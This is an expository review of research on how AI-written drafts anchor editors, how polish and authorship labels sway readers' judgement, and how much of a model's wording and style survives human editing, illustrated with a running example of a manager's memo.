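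The first experiment had 47 participants, recruited online. They practised on 15 students and learned the correct answer each time. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure. In the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58.3%. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25. This trend only just reached statistical significance.

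The second experiment had 479 participants, who knew three facts about each student that the AI lacked, such as weekly study hours. Some of them worked without the AI. In cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people working alone were right 61.8% of the time. People who saw the AI's prediction and had the same 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time. This rose to 43.8% when the researchers also told participants whether the AI's confidence was high or low.

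Collins objects to calling this anchoring bias. The participants had heard that the AI was 85% accurate and had seen it perform at that level, so they had good reason to follow it. The formula supports his objection. If a participant believes the 85% figure, the AI's prediction favours passing by 5.7 to 1, and in the example above she should answer "pass" even with β at 1. A researcher who assumes she knows the true accuracy of 60% would need a β of about 4.3 to explain the same behaviour. Researchers can't tell from her answers alone whether she gave the AI's prediction too much weight or believed the false accuracy figure they gave her.

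Collins also points out that the AI helped people when it was right. Across all cases, people working alone were 61.9% accurate, the AI was 60% accurate, and the four groups that used it scored between 61% and 61.9%. Participants could have avoided every loss from wrong advice only by ignoring the AI completely, and they would then have lost the gains too. In many other prediction tasks the model is better than the person, and Collins argues that people usually adjust its predictions too much. He reanalysed data from an earlier experiment in which people could alter a model's forecasts. One group's changes made no difference to the average error, and another group's increased it.

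Collins is right about the label, but the loss from 61.8% to 37.5% is real, and editors can easily suffer the same kind of loss. After a model gets ten routine memos right, an editor comes to trust it, but that trust may not be justified for an eleventh memo on a subject where the model is weak.

### Experts who label text with a model's help

In the experiments so far, participants gave a number or chose between two answers. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to editing. Four policy experts analysed transcripts of hour-long interviews about AI policy in India. In the first stage, all four drew up lists of topics, but only two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4.

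The two experts without the list found 14 and 21 topics, which they merged into 27. The two with the list found 14 and 12, which they merged into 12. The pair with the list mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics and seldom came up with new ones. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed entirely. One of the five, policing and surveillance, took up only a small part of the interviews, but the experts firmly defended it when they discussed the list. More topics aren't always better, and comparing two pairs of people can't prove much. Still, something similar might happen with the manager's memo, where a reader can easily delete a weak paragraph but has to think of the training problem herself.

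In the second stage, the experts assigned the 20 agreed topics to the paragraphs of four new transcripts. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and corrected the model's labels on another. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0% is chance agreement and 100% is complete agreement), averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its labels. With the labels, they also worked faster, at 225 words per minute rather than 96.

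The size of the effect varied widely. One expert's agreement rose from 29% to 84.4% and another's only from 59.6% to 62.2%, although each had a different transcript in the two conditions. The paper reports an extremely small p-value, but its test treats the 176 paragraphs in each condition as separate observations, even though they came from only four people.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts. The suggestions almost certainly caused the rise in agreement, but part of that rise could be legitimate. Keeping 20 topics in mind is hard, and the model may have reminded the experts of labels they had overlooked. Many paragraphs probably also fit more than one set of labels, so an expert could accept the model's set without making the labeling worse. The study has no independent set of correct labels, so its results don't show how much of the shift toward the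 model's labels improved the work.

Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) repeated the design in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, with six analysts and school improvement plans in which Missouri head teachers set out their goals. They added a condition in which analysts saw the model's suggestions with an instruction to be sceptical of them, because of possible anchoring.

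| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 73.8 | 71.2 | 89.9 |

The warning lowered agreement with the model by only two percentage points. The analysts also worked fastest after reading it, although more careful checking would be expected to take longer. They did the condition with the warning last, however, so practice may explain their speed. The second row shows that analysts who worked alone often disagreed with each other. Suggestions made their labels more consistent, and someone who sees only the final labels might mistake this consistency for accuracy.

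Akter and colleagues also compared how often analysts used each of the 13 topics and found no significant differences between the conditions. This is compatible with the first result, because the model's suggestions can change which sections an analyst labels without changing how many. Suppose an analyst working alone finds attendance goals in sections 1, 2 and 3 of a plan, while the model finds them in sections 3, 4 and 5. If she adopts the model's labels, she agrees with it completely, but her total is still three. The totals are also imprecise. Analysts marked attendance in about 31% of sections without suggestions and 27% with them, a difference with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The anchoring might do little harm to a researcher who only needs totals, but a manager who signs one memo can't rely on errors to cancel out.

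These analysts showed the effect despite their relevant expertise. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among online workers who labelled deliberately ambiguous material, and suggested that specialists might reject a model's suggestions more confidently. The findings on policy experts and school analysts give little support to that idea, though no study here compares specialists with laypeople on the same task.

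### Descriptions that began with a machine's sentence

An experiment on image descriptions comes even closer to editing a draft. Screen readers, which read a screen's contents aloud to blind people, rely on short descriptions of images called alt text. PowerPoint can write alt text automatically, and the user can then edit it. For *Designing Tools for High-Quality Alt Text Authoring*, Mack, Cutrell and colleagues (2021) asked 12 Microsoft employees to describe images, most of them from their own slides. The employees started with an empty box at first and later with PowerPoint's description.

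The researchers rated 24 pairs of descriptions from 1 (irrelevant or inaccurate) to 4 (almost everything described). Descriptions written from scratch averaged 2.96, and those that began with the automatic text averaged 2.38. In these pairs, the automatic text never led to a better result. Eight of the 12 authors still preferred to have it, and nine appreciated it as a starting point.

One photograph showed a young person at a table with a cup of coffee. PowerPoint automatically described it as "A person sitting on a table". One author who started from an empty box wrote two sentences that mentioned curly hair, glasses, an espresso cup and the position of both arms. When she started from the automatic text, she wrote "A young female person sitting on a table, smiling at the camera", adding three details but keeping the mistaken "on a table". In a separate task, eight of 11 authors rated PowerPoint's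 original sentence as acceptable. The blind and low-vision participants who judged it all disagreed, because sitting on a table is quite different from sitting at one.

The rational-advice benchmark is easier to apply here because the authors could see the photograph, so an unreliable caption told them almost nothing about what was in it. Evidence about the image therefore didn't justify moving their descriptions toward the caption. But some authors took the caption as evidence about the task. One had written one or two sentences per image when starting from an empty box but only one when editing, and explained that the automatic texts were single sentences and that "there was no expectation to make them anything more than that." Another left descriptions vague because the automatic ones lacked detail. Inferring the expected length from an example is reasonable, but the inference was wrong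 here because nobody had chosen the example as a model.

The order of the tasks is a weakness because every author used the empty box first, and people may write less the second time they describe something. But they had just thought of a fuller description and could have reused it. Tiredness also doesn't explain well why an author who had correctly placed someone at a table would later leave in wording that put them on top of it. The raters were members of the research team, and the captions came from a system several years old. A current model would probably describe the photograph better, so starting from its text might improve the result.

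The results fit the insufficient adjustment model quite well. Authors changed the text until it seemed good enough, and some admitted that their standard for automatic descriptions was low. The results also fit the simpler explanation that editing a sentence takes less effort than writing two new ones.

### A design that would isolate anchoring in text

All three studies compare people who had a machine's text with people who had none. The text also provides information, saves effort and sets an example, so the comparison can't separate any anchoring from these other effects. Similarity between the draft and the final text doesn't isolate anchoring either. Baumler and colleagues found that edited text stays closer in style to model output than to the writer's own unaided work, but people may keep a sentence because they like it.

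To test whether a first draft anchors its editor, an experiment has to assign different drafts at random, but that isn't enough. Plous mentions an experiment in which people read a randomly chosen essay for or against SALT II, an arms control treaty, and their opinions shifted toward the essay's position. That shift may not have been anchoring, because an essay contains arguments, and a good argument should change a reader's mind. To isolate anchoring, an experiment needs drafts that differ only in ways that carry no information, and editors who know this.

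A researcher could measure anchoring in editing by varying the order of a draft's paragraphs. Two memos would contain the same sentences, but one would put resignations first and the other training. The researcher would toss a coin in front of each editor to decide which memo she gets, as the wheel did for numbers, so nobody could attribute the draft's influence to its order being good advice. Suppose that 80% of the editors who receive resignations first leave them there, and 30% of those who receive training first move resignations to the top. Resignations came first in 100% of the drafts given to one group and 0% of those given to the other, so the retained share is (80 − 30) ÷ (100 − 0), or 50%.

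Some of that 50% could still be due to effort or indifference. The editing program could reduce the role of effort by showing the paragraphs as a shuffled list and requiring every editor to put them in order, so keeping the draft's order takes as much work as changing it. To deal with indifference, the researcher needs to know what people do without a draft. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, solved this problem for numbers by first collecting estimates from a separate group who saw no anchor. They then set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, values that most people find too low or too high.

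The same method would work for the length of a memo. If managers who receive only the facts write 250 words at the 15th percentile and 600 at the 85th, the researcher can prepare drafts of those two lengths with identical facts and tell editors that a coin toss decided which one they received. If the edited memos then average 340 and 480 words, the index is 140 ÷ 350, or 0.4. Figures are harder to test this way. A researcher can put a random number in the draft, label it a placeholder and ask editors for their own estimate, but in ordinary work the 41% appears beside the name of a real survey.

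## How polish and source labels colour the judgement of content

In the manager's memo, the 41% appears in a tidy paragraph with no spelling mistakes. If the good writing makes the figure seem more credible to her, she is showing the halo effect. Psychologists first studied it in how people judge each other.

### Officers and a Belgian teacher

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, after looking at how army officers rated their men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the scores for intelligence correlated at 0.64 with scores for character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. Among eight judges, ratings of general ability as an officer had an average correlation of 0.67 with ratings of flying ability, a highly specialised skill. Thorndike thought the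 judges had formed a general opinion of each man and let it colour every rating.

Correlations alone can't prove a halo effect, as Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect*. Perhaps the cleverer cadets really were fitter and better leaders. Drafts raise the same problem. Careful people tend to produce both good prose and good figures, so a reader who expects the two to go together may be right. To demonstrate a halo, an experimenter has to change the general impression and keep everything else the same.

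Nisbett and Wilson filmed two seven-minute interviews with one psychology teacher, a Belgian with a fairly strong accent. In one he was warm and respectful towards students, and in the other he was cold and distrustful. Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan watched one interview. The students rated how much they would like him as a teacher on an eight-point scale, averaging 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. His accent appealed to about half of the first group and very few of the second.

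The teacher might have smiled more when he was being warm. To check, the researchers showed the films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost equally in both. (Silent films can't rule out a difference in accent.)

The students didn't notice that their liking for the teacher had affected their other ratings. Most of those asked about it said it had not. When the researchers asked instead whether those other qualities had affected how much they liked him, students who had seen the cold interview said his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. They probably had cause and effect backwards. An editor's assurance that she judged a memo purely on its content is therefore weak evidence that she did.

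Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish a weak halo from a strong one. In the weak form, people use a general impression to guess at something they can't observe, which can be sensible. The manager does this if she hasn't looked up the survey and assumes from the memo's tone that the figure is right. The strong form is harder to excuse because people misjudge something in plain view, as the students did with the teacher's face. The manager would do this if she thought half a sentence on training was enough because the rest of the memo read so well.

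A halo can also come from outside the text, such as from what readers believe about the writer. In a 1974 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Landy and Sigall had male students judge an essay by a woman. The students rated it much higher when they believed the writer was attractive, and the difference was largest when the essay was poor.

### Ease of reading

Polish might influence people by making a text easier to read. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily someone takes in information. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the legible statements to be true slightly more often. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easy to process and are also more often true than false, so ease is generally a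 fair cue to truth. It misleads when it comes from a different cause, such as good printing or a skilled copy-editor.

It is less clear that this applies to AI-written drafts, because they aren't always easy to read. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored preprint abstracts for readability, using sentence length and syllables per word. In all three archives they studied, abstracts with signs of AI help scored as harder to read than the others. *Labor market signals* (2026) found something similar in job applicants' cover letters. According to co-author Abbas Nejad, language models removed grammatical errors from the letters but made them less readable by using longer words.

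A draft can look professional and still be slow to read. Readers who trust it may be responding to its correct grammar, confident vocabulary and neat layout, all of which used to take work.

### When polish was evidence

Before language models, it made sense to take good writing as a sign of effort. Suppose that half of all memos rest on careful research, and that 80% of the careful memos are well written but only 20% of the careless ones. Given a well-written memo, the chance that someone researched it carefully is

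0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

Now everyone gets a language model, and the shares of well-written memos rise to 95% and 90%. The chance falls to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The reader can now infer almost nothing from the good writing. A reader who still believes the 80% figure is overconfident, but she may be reasoning correctly from out-of-date figures rather than showing a halo effect. In that case, she would change her mind on learning the new ones. Collins made a similar distinction between anchoring and trust in an AI whose accuracy people had good reason to overestimate.

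*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on research by AI agents, describes how the polish of a scientific manuscript has become a less reliable sign of the care behind it. A rough draft used to give readers some idea of how much work went into a study, and polished writing at least suggested that the author had thought about the presentation. Now even a hasty study with thin results can have clean figures and properly formatted references.

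Kusumegi and colleagues looked for this change in data on 2.1 million preprints, using publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

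The paper concludes that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. But if reviewers gave these papers lower scores, the disguise can't have worked very well on them. They may have spotted the weak research, or they may have marked the papers down because they disliked the style. Kusumegi and colleagues also detected AI use from abstracts alone and probably missed authors who edited the output heavily, and they couldn't establish what caused the reversal. Their evidence that the old cue has lost its value is stronger than their evidence that it still fools experts.

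Employers seem to have adapted as well. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* describes research by Galdin and Silbert on Freelancer.com, where employers may receive around 60 applications within minutes. Before language models, employers there were willing to pay more for workers who sent tailored applications, but afterwards they were not. In the cover-letter study, too, better-written letters did not bring applicants more interviews, partly because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. Someone who reads hundreds of applications soon learns that good writing now takes little effort, but a director who reads two memos a week may take longer to notice.

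### A proposal with two flaws

Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, tested the effect of polish in an experiment published in August 2026. It had 903 office workers review a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It described a new self-help website but no way of getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the website instead of the number of requests.

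Each reviewer saw one of three versions: a rough one, one polished by an AI tool that fixed the grammar, added formatting and replaced plain words with business language, or the polished one marked "Status: Early Draft" with an explicit request for feedback. Compared with reviewers of the rough version, reviewers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely to point out the missing plan for getting people to the website and 15% less likely to point out the wrong measure of success. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback.

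These percentages are relative, and Atlassian doesn't report how many reviewers found each flaw. If 50 in every 100 reviewers of the rough version noticed the missing plan, about 39 in every 100 reviewers of the polished version did. If only 10 noticed it in the rough version, about eight did in the polished one. A language model also classified whether each written answer mentioned a flaw. Atlassian ran the study itself and published it as a short article with advice for customers, though the advice is free and partly discourages the use of AI tools.

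Reviewers of the polished proposal were 1.7 times as likely as reviewers of the rough version to think that the author had put in a lot of effort, and 2.5 times as likely to consider the proposal close to final. Labelling the polished version "Early Draft" reduced the share who considered it close to final from 37% to 21%; the figures imply a share of about 15% for the rough version. The label also removed almost all of the other disadvantages, though the share who credited the author with high effort rose slightly, from 64% to 69%.

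The label's success makes it harder to tell how the polish affected reviewers. Reviewers of the unlabelled version may have overlooked the flaws, or they may have seen them but assumed that the colleague had settled the main points and wanted only small corrections. Holding back would be reasonable when a document looks finished. The explicit request for feedback also complicates the comparison, because it could have encouraged reviewers to look harder or speak up whatever the state of the text. To separate these effects, Atlassian would have had to add the request to the rough version too, and ask every reviewer directly whether the proposal would work.

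Reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished version and read it 31% more slowly. Of all the results, this one fits least well with the idea that polish makes people drop their guard, because they would then be expected to skim. Part of the extra time may come from length. Someone who reads 31% fewer words per minute needs 45% more time for the same text, so if both figures cover the same period, the polished version was also about 12% longer. The business language probably caused the slower reading, which is consistent with the longer words in the cover letters but not with the idea that polish persuades people by making text easier to read.

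Another possible explanation is that reviewers used their attention to work out what the sentences meant and had less left to notice what the proposal lacked. The results with the label count against this, because the label didn't make the wording any simpler, yet reviewers still found nearly as many flaws as in the rough version. But they may have worked harder for a colleague who had asked for help. The experiment is good evidence that AI polish can reduce criticism, but much weaker evidence that the halo effect is the cause.

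Atlassian also reports that polish made no meaningful difference to managers or to people over 45, while entry-level employees and people under 30 found far fewer flaws in the polished version. Experience may well help, since someone who has seen several self-help websites fail will ask who will visit this one. But with about 300 people per version, each age group was fairly small, and Atlassian gives no figures for them, so the evidence is too weak to show that managers are immune.

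In the insurance example, the director is in the position of Atlassian's reviewers. The manager knows her draft took a few seconds, so she has no reason to infer effort from its appearance. The director sees only a well-written page from a colleague and may reasonably assume she spent a morning on it.

### Finished documents in ordinary use

The AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026) provides evidence on how people treat drafts they requested themselves. It covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in January 2026. A version of Claude checked each conversation for 11 behaviours that Anthropic regards as skilful use, such as stating a goal clearly or questioning the model's reasoning.

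In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. The figures below compare those conversations with the rest.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 |
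| Asked the model to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

Users gave more instructions for artifacts than for other output but checked them less. This is surprising because people refined artifacts more often, and across the whole sample, users who refined their work over several turns were much more critical. They were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users who did not refine their work, and four times as likely to point out missing context.

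Anthropic suggests three possible explanations. People may stop asking whether an artifact is right because it looks finished. Artifacts may involve tasks in which facts matter less, such as designing a web page. People may also check them elsewhere, by running the program or showing the document to a colleague. If the manager had opened the survey in another window, found the 14% and corrected the memo in her word processor, the conversation would not show it, so the index can't distinguish a careless user from a careful one who works outside the chat.

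The sample also mixes documents with programs, and people normally check programs elsewhere. A separate figure for memos, reports and letters would be more informative about editing. The differences are only three to five points, so a modest difference in the kinds of task could produce them.

### Length and confident wording

A draft can seem reliable because it is long. Length is a fair cue when a person wrote the draft, since someone who knows little about a subject usually has little to say about it, but a language model can write a page on almost anything. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), people read a model's explanations of its answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate.

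Wording that expresses doubt has the opposite effect. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubts, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. This is a problem for memos, because they are usually impersonal and people like them to sound decisive. If a draft said that resignations "may" have fallen and the manager deleted "may" to tighten the sentence, the director would read a more confident claim than the model made.

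Confident wording doesn't make people believe everything, however. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of answers to general questions from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). GPT-3.5 had written a true answer to each question, one with a subtle invention and one with a gross invention. For the colour of the sun in space, the true answer was white, the subtle invention was pale violet and the gross one was neon green. True answers averaged 3.98, subtle inventions 3.29 and gross inventions 2.56, so people could tell them apart but still leaned towards believing the subtle inventions. Some people may have rejected the gross ones for their sensational style, with its talk of secrets and revelations, which is absent from the wrong figure in the manager's memo.

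Some participants also saw a notice that the answers might contain inaccurate information. Their ratings fell to 3.13 for subtle inventions and 2.30 for gross ones, but stayed at 4.00 for true answers. The notice made people slightly more discerning, not just more suspicious. Like Atlassian's "Early Draft" label, it changed readers' expectations before they judged the text, but its effect was much smaller.

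### Human and AI labels

Polish mostly raises people's opinion of a text, but a label naming AI as the author can lower it. Psychologists sometimes call this lowering a horn effect, the opposite of a halo effect. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) studied this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. The researchers used English translations of 30 of the styles and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Then 556 people compared pairs of texts and chose the one that better matched the style.

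In Haverals and Martin's experiment, people slightly preferred GPT-4's text when neither text was labelled, choosing it 55.3% of the time. They chose it 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the labels were swapped, so that GPT-4's text was presented as the human one. Swapping the labels therefore shifted choices by 13.7 percentage points. Each labelled pair had one text marked as human and one as AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift came from favouring the human label and how much from penalising the AI label. The human label also named Queneau, a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, but only on language models.

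The models were more biased than the people. Thirteen of them made the same choices, and the labels shifted their answers by 34.3 points. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt at it contained nine of them. The models chose this faulty text 28.9% of the time under the AI label and 63.9% of the time under the human one. One model praised it for leaving out the letter. Human participants chose it less often under the human label (18.2%) than under the AI label (38.7%). Only about 30 people judged it under each label, so that difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the human label made them overlook a visible mistake.

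In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found that labels can matter when mistakes are harder to see. They gave 505 people a short introduction to logical fallacies and then showed them 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. One, for example, argued that because fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, people should stick to the tradition. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no label, and rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5. They also rated how much they trusted the commenter.

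| Label | Logic of the flawed comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Sound comments averaged about 3.8 whatever the label. Unsound comments scored only half a point lower when people believed a human had written them, but about 1.4 points lower when there was no label. The AI label did not make people harsher than they were with no label. In this experiment, at least, the labels had an effect only when bad arguments were credited to a human, which raised their ratings, much as happened with the poor essay in Landy and Sigall's experiment.

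People shown the two labels that put a human first also finished sooner, in about 25 minutes on average, compared with 28 for everyone else. Less criticism went with less time here, but with more time in Atlassian's experiment. Reading time is a poor measure of scrutiny unless the texts are equally hard to read, as they were in the fallacy study.

A shift of almost a full point out of five is a large effect for a label, and the result would be worth repeating with longer texts. The comments were short, their topics were mostly uncontroversial, and fallacies were much more frequent than in an editor's ordinary work. Still, the contrast with the missing letter "e" makes sense. Anyone can look for a letter, but even experts often disagree about whether an argument is fallacious, and people are more likely to rely on the author's identity when they can't easily check the text. The three language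 models in the fallacy study, unlike those that judged Queneau, hardly reacted to the labels. Labels may sway language models more when they judge taste than when they judge logic.

Participants understood "human with AI assistance" to mean that a person had the ideas and AI polished them, and "AI with human assistance" to mean the reverse. The second description fits the manager's memo better, since the model chose the arguments and she adjusted the wording. But the memo carries only her name, which in effect labels it as human-written. If the director reacts as the participants did, a weak argument in the memo will seem better than it would have under the model's name.

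The manager could tell the director how she wrote it, but the director might think less of her for it. For Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, 961 office workers rated a fictional colleague who had sent an email summarising a business proposal. Everyone saw the same email, but some also read a note that the colleague had used AI. Those who read the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project and much more likely to think the colleague lazy. When the note mentioned benefits for the team and the client instead of time saved, 51% would recommend the colleague rather than 43%, but this was still well below the figure for colleagues who hadn't mentioned AI.

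The penalty for laziness almost disappeared among workers who said their teams celebrated AI. Atlassian didn't assign people to such teams, so these workers may have liked AI more to begin with. In most other offices, a manager who discloses that AI helped write her memo can expect her director to think less of her, even if the director then reads the arguments more critically.

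## How much of a draft's wording and style survives editing

The remote-work memo reached the director with a shorter opening, the department's name added and one adjective softened, but most of its sentences were still the model's. How much of a draft survives depends on what researchers count, because an editor can reverse the recommendation by changing a few words or keep it while rewording every sentence.

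### Counting words

The simplest measure is edit distance, the smallest number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a version of it for notes that software drafts from recordings of doctors' appointments:

share retained = 1 − (word edits ÷ words in the final text)

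Suppose the manager inserts "rarely" before "reduce" in the draft's sentence "Remote days reduce resignations in most claims departments". The edited sentence has nine words and she added only one, so the share retained is 89%, although the sentence now means nearly the opposite. If she instead deletes 200 words of a 300-word memo and changes nothing else, the formula gives 1 − 200 ÷ 100, or −100%, even though the model wrote every remaining word.

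Other measures count shared words. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) uses two of them. ROUGE-1 is the share of the draft's words that also appear in the final text. BLEU-1 is roughly the share of the final text's words that also appear in the draft, with a penalty for short texts. The shortened memo would score 33% on ROUGE-1 and, before the penalty, 100% on BLEU-1. Both measures ignore word order, so neither score would change if the manager moved the point about training from the end of the memo to the top, even though the director would read a rather different memo.

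Word overlap also counts a synonym as a new word and "the" and "of" as survivals. Texts on the same subject share some vocabulary even when neither is based on the other. When doctors in the study by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues started with an empty box instead of the draft, their replies still had a median ROUGE-1 score of 16%.

### Scoring style

Style can show in punctuation, sentence length or frequent use of "really", and word counts capture little of that. Researchers can instead use a style embedding, a list of numbers that a program calculates from a text. Developers train the program on texts by known authors so that two texts by the same person get similar lists. Researchers then compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same proportions and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

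Baumler and colleagues tested six such programs on texts that their participants had written without AI. They gave each program one of a person's texts and checked whether it ranked that person's other text first among 81 candidates. The best program, LUAR, did so 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. That is impressive for short texts, but LUAR still missed more than half the time.

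LUAR's scores also reflect typing habits. One participant added two sentences to a draft, misspelling "another" and leaving out the space after two commas. The addition raised the text's similarity to the participant's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80, or to 0.70 with the errors corrected. The participant had left out the space after every comma when writing alone, so the habit was real, but few people would think of it as part of their voice.

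### Comparing two drafts

All these measures compare a final text with a single draft, so they can't separate what the draft contributed from what the writer would have written anyway. The retained share avoids this problem by measuring how much of the difference between two drafts remains after editing.

In a hypothetical example, memos are scored for formality from 0 (a chat between friends) to 100 (a contract). Draft A scores 80 and draft B scores 40. The managers who edit them would all write at 60 without a draft. After editing, the memos that began as A average 70 and those that began as B average 50. The edited memos therefore retain (70 − 50) ÷ (80 − 40), or 50%, of the original difference in formality.

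That 50% could arise, for example, if every manager moved her draft halfway towards her own style, or if half of them rewrote theirs completely and the other half changed nothing. The share can also exceed 100% if editors exaggerate a difference, and it becomes erratic when the two drafts barely differ, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. It illustrates what one would want to know, but it isn't an established statistic, and the studies below don't report it.

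### Vows, apologies and eulogies

Baumler and colleagues tested whether people can edit an AI-written draft until it sounds like them. They recruited 100 people online and analysed data from 81, excluding those who didn't finish or didn't edit any drafts. Each person chose six kinds of text from a list of eight, which included wedding vows, apologies, thank-you letters and eulogies, and made up details for each. They wrote two of the texts alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their details into drafts of about 150 words, and they spent at least two minutes editing each one to sound like themselves.

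Editing partly succeeded in making the drafts sound like the person who edited them. It brought the texts closer to that person's unaided writing by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.55) and moved them away from the model's writing by slightly less (g = −0.41). The texts also moved closer to their own editor's style than to other people's, so the participants had done more than make the drafts sound generally human.

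The edited texts were still much closer to the model's style than to their editors' (g = 1.43). For the texts in which people considered personal style most important, editing raised average similarity to their own writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered similarity to the model's writing from 0.73 to 0.69. Editing therefore narrowed the gap between the two scores by about two-fifths, from 0.22 to 0.13.

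Some of the remaining gap may be due to how the study measured personal style. The researchers had only two unaided texts from each person, both written for different tasks from the drafts. Someone may well write a eulogy differently from a thank-you letter, whereas the model's style varied little. On the other hand, the study left out people who never edited a draft, which probably makes editing look more effective than it is in ordinary use, where some people send the draft unchanged.

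Participants rated how well each text captured their style on a five-point scale, and they gave their edited texts about the same ratings as the texts they had written alone (g = 0.01). These ratings correlated only weakly with the LUAR scores (0.24). Participants may have overlooked traces of the model, or LUAR may measure features that matter little to them. If writers recognise their own style in a text, it isn't obvious that a similarity score should count for more than their judgement.

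People don't always feel that text they wrote with AI is their own. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy users of AI said their essays were less in their own voice. Baumler and colleagues had people supply the details and explicitly asked them to edit for style, which may have made the result feel more like their own.

### What people changed and what they left

Participants removed some well-known signs of AI writing more readily than others. Their edited texts contained five times as many contractions as the drafts, and they deleted 23% of the 254 em dashes. They were less likely to notice "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding". Each word appeared roughly 15 to 30 times in the drafts, and participants removed each only twice. None of the three appeared more than once in the texts people wrote alone.

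People made many edits for reasons other than hiding the use of AI. They switched to British spelling, added religious language to condolence letters or replaced "cozy" with "comfortable". One person changed "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others added clichés. In about 31% of the texts, people reported correcting facts, even though the model had worked from details they supplied.

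Two of the published examples show how much editing can vary. In an apology for shouting at a friend in a restaurant, the writer's edits amounted to about a third of the words. The writer admitted to "causing a bit of a scene" and added "to put it mildly!" Similarity to the writer's own style rose by 0.20, and the score from an AI detector fell from near certainty to almost zero. In a set of wedding vows, the edits amounted to about 9% of the words. The writer changed "My love" to "My soon to be husband" and replaced both "quick wit" and "curiosity" with "love". These changes mattered to the writer, but the text came no closer to the writer's usual style, and the detector's score didn't change.

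Across all the texts, the more characters people changed, the more the text tended to move toward their own style, but the correlation was modest, at 0.32. People also removed less of the model's style when personal style mattered less to them. Similarity to the model's writing fell by 0.039 when they gave the importance of personal style the highest rating, and by 0.019 when they rated it lower. This result was exploratory and nearly all the tasks were personal, but it suggests that even more of the model's style would survive in an office memo.

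The AI wording and style that people leave in also make their texts more alike. Different people's edited texts resembled each other much more than their unaided texts did (g = 1.42), though less than the original AI drafts did. A person's edited text was closer in style to other people's edited texts than to that person's own unaided writing.

A similar effect appeared in translation before language models became common. In 2019 Antonio Toral compared machine translations that people had edited with translations written from scratch, and found that the edited ones had a less varied vocabulary and followed the original language more closely.

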